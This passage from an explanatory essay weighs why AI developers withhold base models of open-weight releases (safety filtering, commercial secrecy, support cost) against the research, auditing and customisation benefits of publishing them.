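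OpenAI filtered the pretraining data for gpt-oss, reusing the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear filters it had made for GPT-4o. The unpublished base model should therefore have the same protection. The filters evidently left the model with a good deal of biology, though, since OpenAI found gpt-oss-120b more capable in biology than in the other areas it tested for severe risk. Some of that ability could have come from later training, or from the web browsing that OpenAI allowed in its tests.

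Filtering training data by subject does little about the "unwanted things" in Microsoft's reply, because a model doesn't need specialist knowledge to write an insult. Removing unpleasant text more broadly could also backfire. When Sam and colleagues trained a model only on safe text, it was the most likely of their models to complete harmful prompts.

### The commercial case

A company may also withhold its base model to stop rivals from building products on it. Prime Intellect, for example, built INTELLECT-3 on Z.ai's GLM-4.5-Air-Base, and the result beat Z.ai's own post-trained version at programming. Neither Microsoft nor MiniMax mentioned competition in the replies above, so any commercial motive is an inference from their interests.

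Thinking Machines is a useful test case because it sells customisation. Axios reports that the company is focusing on this rather than trying to beat OpenAI and Anthropic on benchmarks. Willison quotes the company listing "availability on Tinker", its fine-tuning service, as one of the qualities that make its model Inkling good for customisation. Inkling's model card lists full-precision and compressed checkpoints of the finished model, but doesn't mention a base model.

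Inkling's size already gives people who want a different model a reason to pay for Tinker, which weakens the theory that the company withholds the base to make them pay. Inkling has 975 billion weights, and the full-precision checkpoint needs at least 2 terabytes of GPU memory, or 16 Nvidia H200 processors. The compressed checkpoint needs eight. At $2 per GPU-hour, running the model costs $32 an hour at full precision or $16 compressed, and even the compressed version costs about $11,500 a month if it runs day and night. A school network that wanted to train an adapter for an afternoon would probably rent time on a service such as Tinker whether or not it could download the base.

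Withholding the base also does little to protect the company from rivals. Inkling's Apache 2.0 licence already lets them build and sell products on the finished model, which includes most of what the company paid for in pretraining and reinforcement learning. A rival making a coding agent would probably prefer the finished model to the base. Customers who want different behaviour are most likely to choose the base, and the company could earn money from them by offering it on Tinker.

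Secrecy may be a better commercial reason for keeping the base model back. Anyone with both the base and post-trained checkpoints can estimate what post-training rewarded and how much skill it added. A company that sells expertise in post-training has more reason than most to keep that information secret.

Within two days of the release of Thinking Machines' *Inkling*, a user asked for the base weights on the model's Hugging Face page. The request had no visible reply on 17 July 2026, but it was only about ten hours old, so that means little. Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines* reports that the company has since released Inkling-Small, which has 276 billion weights and uses 12 billion for each token. If the company offered a base checkpoint for training on Tinker but not for download, that would be strong evidence of a commercial motive, while publishing one for download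 would be evidence against it.

A company that keeps its base model back can also lose users. A user called rombodawg, who wanted to customise Phi-3, complained that training on top of instruct models in general is a bad idea because the loss is "horrible", and threatened to use Llama 3 instead. This is one person's experience, but it fits with Wu and colleagues' finding that a post-trained Qwen3 model started with a higher loss on new examples than its base did.

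In many cases, developers may hold back the base model because another checkpoint takes time to test, document and support, and Kimi K2's download counts suggest that few people would use a base model directly. This would explain MiniMax's reply as well as any theory about safety or competition.

### The case for publishing

A published base model gives researchers a baseline for judging what post-training changed. The finished Phi-4 model scores only 3.0 on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, and Abdin and colleagues report that the base model scored higher. They explain that Microsoft deliberately trained the model to decline questions it didn't know the answer to instead of making something up, and they consider this an improvement despite the lower score. Microsoft could compare the two models, but an outsider with only the finished one would find it hard to tell whether post-training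 had made it more cautious or had damaged its knowledge.

Publishing a base model also has a safety benefit, because auditors can compare it with the post-trained model. An auditor who finds that an assistant avoids a political subject, or gives worse advice to some users, can ask the base model the same questions to see whether the problem was there before post-training. O'Brien and colleagues released their filtered and unfiltered models partly so that others could compare them and study what removing the data had changed.

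Some people want a base model for reasons that have little to do with refusals. In another Hugging Face thread titled *Base model*, one user said a base release would be "incredibly valuable" for adapting the model to a new language. Huang and colleagues needed a base model for the same purpose when they made their Chinese-speaking assistant from Llama 2.

For the schools and the library, the main benefit of a base model is freedom from one developer's values. Safety training covers more than dangerous requests. Microsoft's simulated attacks on Phi-4 included conversations about child grooming and violence, which almost everyone would want a model to refuse, but also about popular conspiracy theories and prejudice against real people. Reasonable people disagree about what belongs in those last two categories. The schools might find that a company's idea of prejudice conflicts with their traditional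 teaching about marriage. A developer that withholds its base model for safety also withholds the version it hasn't yet trained to give its own answers to such questions.

A developer can publish the post-trained model first and the base model later, once other open models are as capable and people have had time to find problems. Nobody can recall published weights, so waiting is the more cautious choice, and outside parties still get the base model, but later.

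The developer could also give the base model only to people who apply. O'Brien and colleagues used a hazardous-biology test whose creators already share a related set of documents this way. Access by application would be enough for many researchers and auditors. It would suit the schools and the library less well, because the developer would have to approve their plans for the model and might refuse if it disliked the values they wanted to train in.
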